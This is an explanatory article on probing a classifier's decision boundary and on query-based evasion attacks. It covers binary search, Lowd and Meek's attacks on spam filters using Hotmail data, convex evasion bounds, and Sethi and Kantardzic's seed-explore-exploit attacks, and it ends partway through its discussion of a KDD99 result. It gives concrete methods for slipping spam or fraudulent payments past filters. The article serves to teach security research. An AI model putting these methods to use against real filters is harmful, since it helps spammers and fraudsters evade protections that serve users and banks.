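# Probing a Model's Decision Boundary Before an Attack

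## Decision boundaries and what queries reveal about them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, an image classifier names the object in a photograph, and a bank's fraud check approves or refuses a card payment. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning, which means fitting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to examples whose classes are already known. Boundary probing means submitting chosen inputs to a finished classifier and using its answers to work out where its output changes from one class to another. Someone who knows where these changes occur can often alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call this an evasion attack, and if the alteration is small by some stated measure, they call the altered input an adversarial example.

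Each submitted input is a query, or probe. Queries cost money and take time, and they may expose the attacker. Research on probing therefore often focuses on how much of the boundary an attacker needs to know and what limits the number of queries.

### Regions and boundaries

Before a classifier can handle a payment or an email, software turns it into a list of numbers. Each number is a feature, and the set of all possible lists is the feature space. With two features it fits on a sheet of paper. Suppose a toy fraud check looks only at the amount of a payment and at the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home. Write x₁ for the amount in hundreds of dollars and x₂ for the distance in hundreds of kilometres, and let the check compute

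s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 10

and refuse the payment whenever s is above zero. A $200 payment 100 km from home gives s = −6 and goes through. An $800 payment 500 km from home gives s = 8, and the check refuses it.

On the sheet of paper, the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 10 separates the refused payments from the accepted ones. Each side is a decision region, the set of all inputs that get the same label, and the line is the decision boundary. *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) gives the same definition for any number of features and classes. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with D features it becomes a flat surface of D − 1 dimensions. Real boundaries often bend, and the teaching page *Decision Boundaries* notes that a region can consist of several areas that do not touch. An attacker who has found one stretch of boundary therefore cannot be sure that no other stretch is closer.

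Probing is also harder than a drawing of the space suggests. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a real attacker has to submit an actual email or payment, which the system converts into a list of numbers for the classifier. Many objects may convert to the same list, and some lists correspond to no possible object.

### What comes back from a query

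Most classifiers compute a score for every class and pick the class with the highest score. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses these scores to define the boundary exactly. For an input classified as A, it subtracts A's score from the highest score among the other classes. The boundary is the set of inputs where this difference is zero, so that two classes tie. In the toy example, s plays the same role as this difference.

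A service may return a numerical score with the label, showing how strongly the model favours a class, or it may return only the label, known as a hard label. In the toy example, if the check returns s, an attacker can recover the whole formula with three queries. The $200 payment at 100 km gives −6. Adding $100 gives −5, so the weight on the amount is 1. Adding 100 km instead gives −4, so the weight on distance is 2, and the constant −10 follows by subtraction. With D features, the same method takes D + 1 queries. If the check returns only "accepted" or "refused", all three payments come back "accepted" and the attacker learns almost nothing.

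Neural networks are not this simple, but scores are still valuable when attacking them. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that an adversarial example takes dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels alone. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These counts depend on the model and on how small the final change to the input must be, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Label-only access is still the most worrying case if *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) is right that deployed applications typically return only labels.

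Both kinds of service just described, those that return scores and those that don't, are black boxes, meaning that an outsider can see the model's answers but not its parameters or training data. An attacker with full or "white-box" access has the parameters and can calculate on a private machine which changes would move an input towards the boundary, without querying the target. The main reason to study such an attacker, given by NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. NIST also describes a range of "gray-box" situations between the two, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters.

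### Binary search

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can tell apart at most 2ᵏ possibilities. An answer provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the attacker was already 99 percent sure of a refusal, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits. Queries deep inside a region therefore reveal little compared with queries whose outcome is in doubt.

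Binary search is the simplest procedure that follows this rule. It starts from one accepted input and one refused input. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps whichever half still has an accepted end and a refused end, and repeats.

In the toy example, the attacker starts with an accepted payment of $200 at 100 km and a refused payment of $800 at 500 km. The check refuses the midpoint, $500 at 300 km, so the crossing lies in the lower half of the line between them. The check then accepts $350 at 200 km and $425 at 250 km but refuses $462.50 at 275 km, which narrows the crossing to one sixteenth of the line. After ten queries, the remaining piece is 1/1,024 of the line, a window of about 60 cents and 400 metres around the true crossing at $457 and 271 km. Ten more queries would narrow it to about one millionth of the line.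 No other strategy can guarantee a better result with yes-or-no answers, because picking one piece out of 1,024 takes ten bits and each answer gives at most one.

Attackers used binary search to find the decision boundaries of watermark detectors before they used it against machine learning models. A watermark detector checks whether an image carries a hidden mark, so it is a two-class classifier. *SurFree* (2020) traces this use of binary search back to 1997. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) found that researchers in watermarking and machine learning had unknowingly developed similar attacks and defences in parallel.

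The ten queries don't include those needed to find the starting inputs. Binary search needs an input on each side of the boundary, and if the classifier accepts only one in a thousand of the inputs an attacker can think to try, finding the first accepted one will take around a thousand queries. An attacker who already has an ordinary legitimate email or payment can skip this step. The line between the two inputs may also cross the boundary several times, in which case the search finds one crossing without revealing whether there are others.

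### One point on a very large surface

The attacker now has one point on the boundary but doesn't know which way the boundary runs from there. In the toy example, a second point found along a different line would determine the boundary, since two points fix a straight line. Determining a flat boundary in D dimensions takes D points in general position. The image classifier Inception v3, one of the networks attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. At ten queries a point, even a perfectly flat boundary would take roughly 2.7 million queries to determine. A neural network's boundary isn't flat, and no fixed number of points is enough to determine a surface that can bend anywhere.

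The number of probes an attacker needs depends heavily on what they already know about the system. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that even a reply as simple as "Request denied" could let an attacker map which inputs a system accepts. They reasoned that if the attacker doesn't know what type of boundary the system uses, the number of probes could be proportional to the size of the feature space. Dividing each feature into ten steps gives 100 cells with two features and 10²⁰ with twenty. If the attacker knows the learning algorithm, a few well-chosen probes may be enough, and the researchers advised defenders to assume that the attacker does know it. They left open the problem of finding a mathematical bound on how much a single answer can leak about a particular learner.

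### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker usually has a particular input in mind, such as the spammer's message, and the best evading version is the one closest to it. Three measures of distance are in common use. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists them with their older names, Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distance. The table applies them to the refused payment of $800 at 500 km, counting $100 or 100 km as one unit.

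| Measure | What it computes | Smallest change that gets the payment accepted | Size | Size of the change found by binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 (Manhattan) | Sum of all the changes | 400 km less | 4.00 | 5.71 |
| l2 (Euclidean) | Straight-line distance | $160 and 320 km less | 3.58 | 4.12 |
| l-infinity (Chebyshev) | Largest single change | $267 and 267 km less | 2.67 | 3.43 |

The nearest boundary point is different under each distance measure, and binary search found none of them. It finds where one line crosses the boundary, and the nearest crossing is generally in another direction. Much of the work on later attacks has gone into finding that direction with few queries.

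With many features, the measures can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Suppose an image of Inception's size has values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 1/255, the smallest step that ordinary image files can store, is a change of about 0.004 by l-infinity, 2 by l2 and 1,052 by l1. Flipping a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of exactly 1 by all three, so it is larger than the first change by l-infinity but smaller by l2 and l1. In one extreme case, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* made Inception misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could see. The same paper notes that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Outside images, these measures are even less reliable guides to which changes matter. A thief may care about the $160 but not the extra 400 km, in which case the sensible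 measure is how much the thief loses by making the change.

### Two senses of "exploratory"

The vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes largely from Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks along three axes. The first is the kind of harm, either letting bad inputs through or causing so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The second is how specific the target is, from one particular input to any input that works. The third is influence. Causative attacks tamper with the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and use other means, "such as probing the learner or offline analysis", to discover information.

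That makes "exploratory" a very broad term. Huang and colleagues, restating the scheme five years later, count disguising a spam message with innocent words as an exploratory attack, even if the spammer has never tested the filter. The exploration phase is narrower: it covers only the queries an attacker makes to learn about a model before sending the inputs meant to do harm. An exploratory attack in the 2006 sense may have a long exploration phase or none.

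### What an attacker does with the answers

An attacker can use the exploration phase to estimate where the boundary runs, either everywhere or in the part that matters, and then pick harmful inputs on the accepted side. The first theoretical work on spam filters did this for flat boundaries, and a later framework for attacking online services made exploration and attack two explicit stages. Estimating the boundary takes many queries, but the attacker only has to do it once and can use the result for many different inputs.

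An attacker with just one message to deliver can search directly for a weak point without mapping the whole boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed that this can work for classifiers in which one of the two regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Estimating the whole boundary of such a region is hard in general, but the number of queries needed to find an accepted input close to the best one for the attacker grows only polynomially with the number of features. According to Huang and colleagues, one of these search algorithms even beat the earlier mapping method on flat boundaries, where mapping should do best. They cautioned that even a polynomial number of queries may be impractical against a filter that looks at hundreds of thousands of words, but noted that a real spammer doesn't need a nearly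 optimal message and can stop at the first one that is good enough.

The attacker can also copy the model and study the copy. They collect the target's answers to many inputs, train a surrogate model on them, and attack the surrogate on a private machine, where they have full access and use up no further queries. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, and NIST cites several papers that connect this to an overlap between the decision boundaries that different models learn. Making the copy is a form of model extraction, the recovery of a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers. Quiring and colleagues note that this is itself a breach of confidentiality, even if no evasion follows. The weak point is transferring the attack to the target. Chen and colleagues object that such attacks often need a carefully designed surrogate, or even some of the target's training data,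 which an outsider may not have.

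## Spam filters and the first theory of probing

The first theory of probing came out of the contest between spammers and statistical spam filters. A simple filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Like the toy fraud check, it is a linear classifier, so its decision boundary is flat. A spammer can offset the words that sell the product by adding words with negative weights, but first has to find out which words have negative weights.

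### Early experiments with feedback

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that Graham-Cumming had presented in 2004. Both targeted POPFile, a spam filter from his own project. In the first, he padded a short spam message with random words and got no feedback. Only 0.04 percent of the padded messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that let him detect whether the message had arrived. Whenever a message got through, he used its random words to train a second filter, an early example of a surrogate model. This eventually gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

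He considered the attack impractical. If the 0.04 percent success rate held here too, only about four of the 10,000 messages got through. The rest landed deep inside the flagged region and revealed little.

Commercial spammers also tested their messages. Dark Reading's *Inside One Of The World's Biggest Botnets* reports on Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that sent 87.7 billion emails in just under four weeks of 2010. If a filter caught a message, the spammers reworked it until it could get through.

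### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this trial and error into a mathematical problem. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one flagged message and one accepted message, and can submit any other message but sees only whether the filter flags it. The attacker also has an ideal message, such as the most effective sales pitch, and knows how much worse every other version would be.

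Formally, a message is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n features. The classifier c gives c(x) = 1 if it flags the message and c(x) = 0 if it accepts it, and a function a(x) gives the attacker's cost of using x. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest accepted message:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek mostly worked with a linear cost. If z is the ideal message and pᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit, then

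a(x) = p₁|x₁ − z₁| + … + pₙ|xₙ − zₙ|

This is the l1 distance with a weight on each feature. A spammer would give a high weight to removing the product's name and a low weight to removing most other words.

The attacker succeeds against a whole class of filters if one algorithm always finds a message of minimal cost with polynomially many queries. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. When this is too strict, Lowd and Meek require only an accepted message that costs at most k times the minimum. The definition does not require the attacker to learn the whole boundary.

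With some filters, an attacker has no efficient way to find the most useful message that gets through. Suppose each of the n features is a yes-or-no question, so that there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and the filter accepts exactly two of them. If the attacker starts with the less useful one, every other message they try is flagged until they find the better one by luck or exhaustive search. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the shape of the boundary, and for their main results Lowd and Meek assumed it was flat.

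### Measuring the weights of a linear filter

A linear filter flags a message when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > T, and the attacker knows neither the weights nor the threshold T. To learn them, the attacker first looks for a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature, with one flagged and the other accepted. That feature's weight is positive if the flagged input has the higher value and negative if it has the lower. To find a sign witness, the attacker starts with a flagged message and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted one. The label must change at some step, so the search takes at most n queries.

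For example, a filter might have weights 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 10, and an attacker's ideal input might be (2, 2, 1). The filter flags this input because its total is 13. The attacker knows that the filter accepts (0, 0, 0), and changes the first feature from 2 to 0. This gives (0, 2, 1), with a total of 5, which the filter accepts. The flagged and accepted inputs form a sign witness for the first feature, so its weight must be positive. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so the attacker can call this weight 1 and measure the others against it.

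A binary search on the first feature finds the boundary at (1.25, 2, 1). The attacker then lowers the first feature by one unit, to (0.25, 2, 1), which puts the input below the threshold by the weight of that feature. Next, the attacker does a line search on each of the other features, moving it in growing steps until the label changes and then using binary search to locate the change. The second feature has to rise by 2 to make up for the missing unit, so its weight is 1/2. The third has to rise by 4, so its weight is 1/4. These are the true weights divided by four.

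If a feature has a negative weight, the label changes when the attacker moves the feature in the opposite direction. If very large steps in both directions leave the label unchanged, the attacker treats the weight as zero. Lowd and Meek showed that the penalties the attacker assigns to changing each feature determine how large those steps have to be, because a feature with a tiny weight and an ordinary penalty can't be the best one to change. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the weights.

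Once the attacker has the weights, evasion is simple. Suppose that changing the three features costs 4, 1 and 1 per unit. The total has to fall by 3, from 13 to 10.

| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Change needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The lowest-cost change is to reduce the second feature by 1.5. This gives (2, 0.5, 1), with a total of exactly 10, which the filter accepts because it flags only totals above 10. Spreading the change over several features wouldn't help, because each unit of cost lowers the total by 2 when spent on the second feature and by only 1 when spent on either of the others. Against any linear filter with continuous features, the attacker only has to change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. The minimal adversarial cost is the excess over the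 threshold divided by that ratio, here 3/2. The measured weights are approximate, so the attacker may pick a slightly worse feature, but Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can still get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost.

### When a word is either there or not

Most features of a spam filter, however, are yes-or-no. An email either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker can't lower a feature by 1.5 or run a line search on it. Even finding out which words matter becomes hard. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given yes-or-no feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so a proposed witness is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

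Their proof builds on the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter flags totals above 17. The fifth word can change a label only if the other words in the message add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. If the threshold were 18, no combination would add up to it, and the fifth word would never change a label. Determining whether the fifth word has a sign witness therefore means solving a subset sum problem, which is hard for long lists of large numbers even if the attacker knows every weight.

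None of this protects the filter, because an attacker doesn't need to know about every word. Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm for the case where every added or removed word counts equally. It starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one. It then tries to undo each difference, and to replace each pair of differences with a single new one, keeping any change that the filter still accepts. Each success brings the message one word closer to the ideal. The algorithm stops when no such change works, and the final message differs from the ideal by at most twice as many words as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

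To see why, suppose that the changes have to lower the total by at least 10 and that two well-chosen changes would do it. At least one of those two must lower it by 5 or more. Now suppose the algorithm had stopped with five changes. It couldn't undo any of them, so any four must lower the total by less than 10. If we split four of them into two pairs, one pair must lower it by less than 5. Swapping that pair for the single change that lowers it by 5 or more would have kept the message acceptable, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share. The factor of two holds only if the spammer minds every change equally.

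### Testing the algorithm on Hotmail data

Lowd and Meek tried this on filters they had trained themselves, using 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had volunteered to label. The messages yielded almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. One filter was a naive Bayes model, which calculates each word's weight independently of the other words, using its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy or "maxent" model, which fits all the weights together to separate the two types of mail. Both filters wrongly flagged 10 percent of the legitimate test mail. Lowd and Meek attributed this partly to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers.

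The simulated attacker didn't know the full list of features and worked from one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words from the filter's features. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
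|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maxent | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maxent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random | Maxent | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The typical attack changed 10 to 17 percent more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50 percent more, well below the proven limit of 100 percent. Searching the short lists took far fewer queries and required only a few extra words per message. The median number of queries was between 5 and 25 per word on the list.

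These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no sign witness, which were 16.3 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of the maxent runs. In this first step, the attacker could swap only words in the body of the two messages, and sometimes other features, such as those from the headers, decided the label whatever the body contained. Lowd and Meek expected that a real attacker could usually get round this by adjusting the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, but they didn't test it.

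### Spreading the cost over many messages

Sending 100,000 queries to deliver one message makes no sense for a spammer, who would want to learn something reusable. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that would help any message. They pointed out that an attacker using Graham-Cumming's approach learns very little if the filter keeps blocking everything. Their attacker instead starts at the boundary, by finding two messages that differ in a single word, one barely flagged and the other barely accepted. The attacker then adds one dictionary word to the barely flagged message. If the filter accepts the result, that word has a negative weight.

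A longer version of the attack also ranks the words. The attacker adds a known "spammy" word to the barely flagged message and checks which good words can outweigh it. The table shows how many added words got half of the currently blocked spam accepted, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
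| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The attacker who made no queries picked words that are common in public collections of English text but rare in spam. This worked far better than choosing dictionary words at random. Random words made a message look more like spam because so many spammers had already padded their messages with them. A few thousand queries greatly improved the word lists, especially against the maxent filter, and another 60,000 or so roughly halved the number of words needed.

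The maxent filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, yet it was easier to evade. It had more words with large weights, and an attacker who finds those words needs only a few of them.

The number of test queries a spammer can justify depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The highest median in the Hotmail test was 261,000 queries, which for an operation like Cutwail would have been about three in every million messages sent.

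### Evasion without a map

When features are continuous, Lowd and Meek's attacker measures every weight and so learns the whole boundary before using it. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues explain why the direct search described earlier can skip this step when the flagged region is convex. Learning such a region in full can take exponentially many queries, but an evader needs only one input that gets past every filter consistent with the answers so far, with little more change than each filter requires. Those filters can differ widely elsewhere.

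Their method uses the cost ball, the set of all inputs that cost at most C to reach from the attacker's ideal input. Under the l1 measure, the ball is a diamond in two dimensions. With D features, it has 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature by the full amount that C allows. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners. If the filter flags all the corners and the flagged region is convex, the filter flags the entire ball, so evasion costs more than C. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input that costs exactly C.

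The fraud check's $800 payment at 500 km is an example. At a cost of 3, the four corners are payments of $500 and $1,100 at 500 km, and payments of $800 at 200 km and 800 km. The check refuses all four, so no payment within that cost can succeed. At a cost of 5, it accepts the corner with $800 at 0 km, so the minimal cost, which is 4, must lie between 3 and 5.

Nelson and colleagues' multi-line search repeats this test at costs between the two bounds. Because it aims for a result within a certain percentage of the minimum, it picks the geometric mean of the bounds each time, here √(3 × 5), or about 3.87. As soon as one corner gets through, the search stops testing at that cost. It also drops every direction in which the filter has already flagged the corner at that cost, since convexity guarantees that nothing cheaper in that direction will get through either. If the upper bound starts at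 C⁻ and the lower bound at C⁺, and the attacker will accept a result within a fraction ε of the minimum, the number of steps is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. Each step takes at most 2D queries, so the total is at most 2DL.

With 100 features, bounds that start a factor of 1,024 apart and a tolerance of 10 percent, L is 7. The search then takes at most 7 × 200 = 1,400 queries. If the attacker makes the tolerance 10,000 times stricter, L rises only to 20 and the limit to 4,000 queries.

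Nelson and colleagues also designed a variant that searches a single direction for several steps before it checks the others. Its worst-case number of queries grows with the square root of L, rather than with L as in the simpler search. In the 100-feature example, its guaranteed limit is 1,407 queries, so it offers no advantage there. At the stricter tolerance, its limit of 2,220 is a real saving, although few spammers would care about precision to a thousandth of a percent.

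Nelson and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method needs at least D queries or L queries, whichever is larger, which is 100 in the example. Suppose an attacker has sent only 99 queries in a space of 100 features. The flagged queries and the ideal input fit into a flat slice of the space. One filter consistent with the answers flags everything up to the highest possible cost. Another flags only a thin region around the slice, and an attacker can evade it at the lowest possible cost by leaving the slice. The attacker can't tell the two filters apart, and no single input is nearly optimal against both. The worst-case requirement for 100 features is therefore between 100 and 1,400 queries.

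### Where the guarantee breaks down

The corner test depends on measuring cost by l1. Under l2 the cost ball is round, and the region between any modest number of test points on its surface leaves much of the ball uncovered. A convex flagged region can cover all the test points and still leave a cheap way out between them. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* proves that, for l2 cost, every algorithm needs at least

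α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

in the worst case. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10 percent, that comes to about 10³⁷ queries. Getting within twice the minimum still takes at least 1.3 million. An attacker willing to settle for roughly ten times the minimum can go back to the 200 corners of the diamond, because an l1 ball always contains an l2 ball of one tenth its size in 100 dimensions.

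These are worst cases over all convex regions. The nearest point on a flat boundary is easy to find under l2 too, since the attacker can measure the weights and calculate it. The bound rules out a method that works efficiently against every convex filter, but a particular filter may still be easy to evade.

The attacker's search also depends on which side of the boundary is convex. An anomaly detector may accept everything inside a ball of normal behaviour and flag the rest, so its accepted region is convex. The diamond can then touch the accepted region along an edge while all its corners are still outside. For this case, Nelson and colleagues used a random walk through the accepted region, repeatedly cutting away the part further from the attacker's ideal input. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but is about ten billion for 100 features, ignoring constants and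 logarithmic factors.

### What real filters withhold

All these results assume that the attacker sees an answer to every query. Graham-Cumming argued that a mail system could easily defeat probing by suppressing bounce messages, error codes and remote images. That works if the attacker has no access to an inbox behind the filter. But *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* notes that a spammer can open an account with a public email service and see which messages arrive.

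The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the full list of features. The Hotmail experiment suggests that a small part of the list is often enough, since lists of 1,000 words did nearly as well as the dictionary. But the search can fail when the list omits the decisive features, as in the runs that found no sign witness.

Free choice of inputs is a bigger assumption, because a corner of the cost ball may be a list of numbers that no real email produces. The conclusion that one change is enough doesn't carry over to words either. In the *Good Word Attacks* experiments, the most helpful single feature supplied 13 percent of what the median blocked message needed to get past the naive Bayes filter, and 63 percent for the maxent filter. The corner search also makes the attacker's intentions easy to infer, because it starts from the spammer's real message and sends many near-copies of it.

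A filter that sometimes gives a random answer would break the algorithms as written, but Lowd and Meek expected attackers to repeat queries and average the results. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gave a more general reason to doubt that a filter can hide its boundary. If the defender could learn the filter efficiently from labelled examples, an attacker can use the same method to learn it from the filter's answers, whatever the shape of the boundary. But this guarantee covers the average error on typical inputs. A copy could be right about nearly all ordinary mail and still be wrong about the unusual message a spammer wants to send, so the result doesn't replace the guarantees about minimal cost.

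The remaining assumption is that the filter stays the same while the attacker studies and exploits it. Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, their best word lists reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99.9 percent for maxent. After they retrained the filters on mail that included examples of the attack, the reduction was at most 0.15 percent. They used test results to choose how heavily to weight those examples, which probably made retraining look more effective than it was, and they didn't let the attacker probe the retrained filter. Retraining makes an old word list useless, but the spammer can start probing again, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that defenders would retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

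## Exploring before attacking on ten datasets and a Google service

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) studies an attacker who wants thousands of inputs that get past the classifier, varied enough that the defender can't end the campaign by blocking a few. These inputs can lie anywhere in the feature space, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer has a particular message to deliver and wants to change it as little as possible. Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker knows how many features the classifier uses and what values they can take, and sees only hard labels.

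The attack framework, seed-explore-exploit, is named after its three phases. In the seed phase, the attacker finds one accepted input and, for one of the two strategies below, one rejected input. A spammer could take a legitimate email from their own inbox, but in the experiments the attacker submitted random points. In the explore phase, the attacker uses a fixed number of queries to learn about the target. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses that knowledge to generate attack inputs without waiting for more answers. Exploration is worthwhile only if the attack inputs greatly outnumber the probes.

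### Collecting accepted points

The simpler strategy is the anchor points attack. The attacker collects inputs that the target has accepted, called anchor points, and makes attack inputs that resemble them, without trying to find the boundary.

All features are on a scale from 0 to 1. For each probe, the attacker picks one of the anchor points at random, adds random noise to every feature and submits the result. If the target accepts it, it becomes another anchor point. The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation is the search radius:

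R = 0.1 + 0.4 × (number of probes accepted so far ÷ number of probes made)

If the target has accepted half the probes, the radius is 0.3. If it has accepted nearly all of them, the radius approaches 0.5, wide enough that a new probe has little in common with its starting point. When the target rejects probes, the radius shrinks and new probes stay closer to their starting points.

The attacker makes each attack input by picking two anchor points, adding noise with a radius of 0.1 to each, and choosing a random point on the line between them. This last step comes from a standard method for enlarging the smaller class in an unbalanced dataset. It works especially well if the target's boundary is flat, because the accepted region is then convex and only the added noise can push an attack input over the boundary.

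### Copying the boundary

The reverse engineering attack looks for the boundary. The attacker starts with one accepted point a and one rejected point r, and submits a probe near the midpoint between them. The probe is not placed exactly at the midpoint because exact midpoints would all lie on the line between the two starting points and would not show which way the boundary runs.

Each probe therefore takes a sideways step. The attacker draws a random direction v and removes the part of it that runs along the line d = a − r, which leaves a direction at right angles to the line:

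u = v − [(v · d) ÷ (d · d)] d

The probe is the midpoint plus a step of random length, up to 0.25, in the direction of u. In the toy fraud check, the first midpoint was a refused payment of $500 at 300 km. A sideways step of one unit from there can lead to a payment of $555 at 217 km, which the check accepts. The attacker adds each probe to the list of accepted or rejected points, draws a new pair from the two lists, and repeats. The probes spread out along the boundary as this continues.

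When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a linear surrogate on all the labelled probes. They then run the anchor points search against the surrogate, where queries are unlimited, and use the results to generate attack inputs. Because the attacker can check these inputs against the surrogate, they can increase the noise radius from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Results against a linear target

Sethi and Kantardzic tested both attacks on ten public datasets with between 208 and 494,021 examples. Seven came from ordinary classification tasks, such as telling handwritten zeros from eights, with one class arbitrarily treated as malicious. The other three were security datasets describing emails (Spambase), network connections (KDD99), and the mouse movements of people and bots (CAPTCHA). The target was a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary chosen to leave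 a wide margin on both sides. Each attack made 1,000 exploratory probes and then generated 2,000 attack inputs. The results are averages over 30 runs, and the evasion rate is the share of attack inputs that the target accepted.

| Dataset | Features | Target's accuracy | Evasion, anchor points | Surrogate's accuracy | Evasion, reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits08 | 16 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
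| Credit | 61 | 79% | 98% | 71% | 80% |
| Cancer | 10 | 97% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Qsar | 41 | 87% | 100% | 42% | 99% |
| Sonar | 60 | 88% | 99% | 61% | 98% |
| Theorem | 51 | 72% | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 78% | 98% | 71% | 95% |
| Spambase | 57 | 91% | 93% | 59% | 71% |
| KDD99 | 41 | 99% | 99% | 55% | 93% |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 100% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The anchor points attack had an average evasion rate of 97.7 percent, and the reverse engineering attack 91.2 percent. The target's accuracy on ordinary data did not protect it. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2017) concluded in *'Security Theater'*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better security.

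The reverse engineering attack did worst on Spambase, Credit and Theorem. On Spambase, many features have mostly values near zero and a few much larger ones, so random points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 explore the space poorly. For Credit and Theorem, Sethi and Kantardzic blamed the data, which a flat boundary can't separate well. That explains why the surrogate had low accuracy on the data, but not why it failed to copy the target, whose own boundary was flat. More probes helped on all three datasets. The evasion rate rose to about 85 percent at around 1,500 probes and then levelled off.

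The reverse engineering attack is not especially efficient against a linear target. At about 20 queries per feature, Lowd and Meek's line searches could measure all 57 weights of a linear Spambase filter in roughly 1,100 queries, as long as the service accepted values outside the usual range. But the line searches need a flat boundary, while the reverse engineering attack can also work when the boundary is only roughly flat.

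### How a poor copy can work

On KDD99, the surrogate classified only 55 percent of the real connections correctly, little better than chance. Yet the target accepted 93 percent of the attack inputs that the attacker made using the surrogate.

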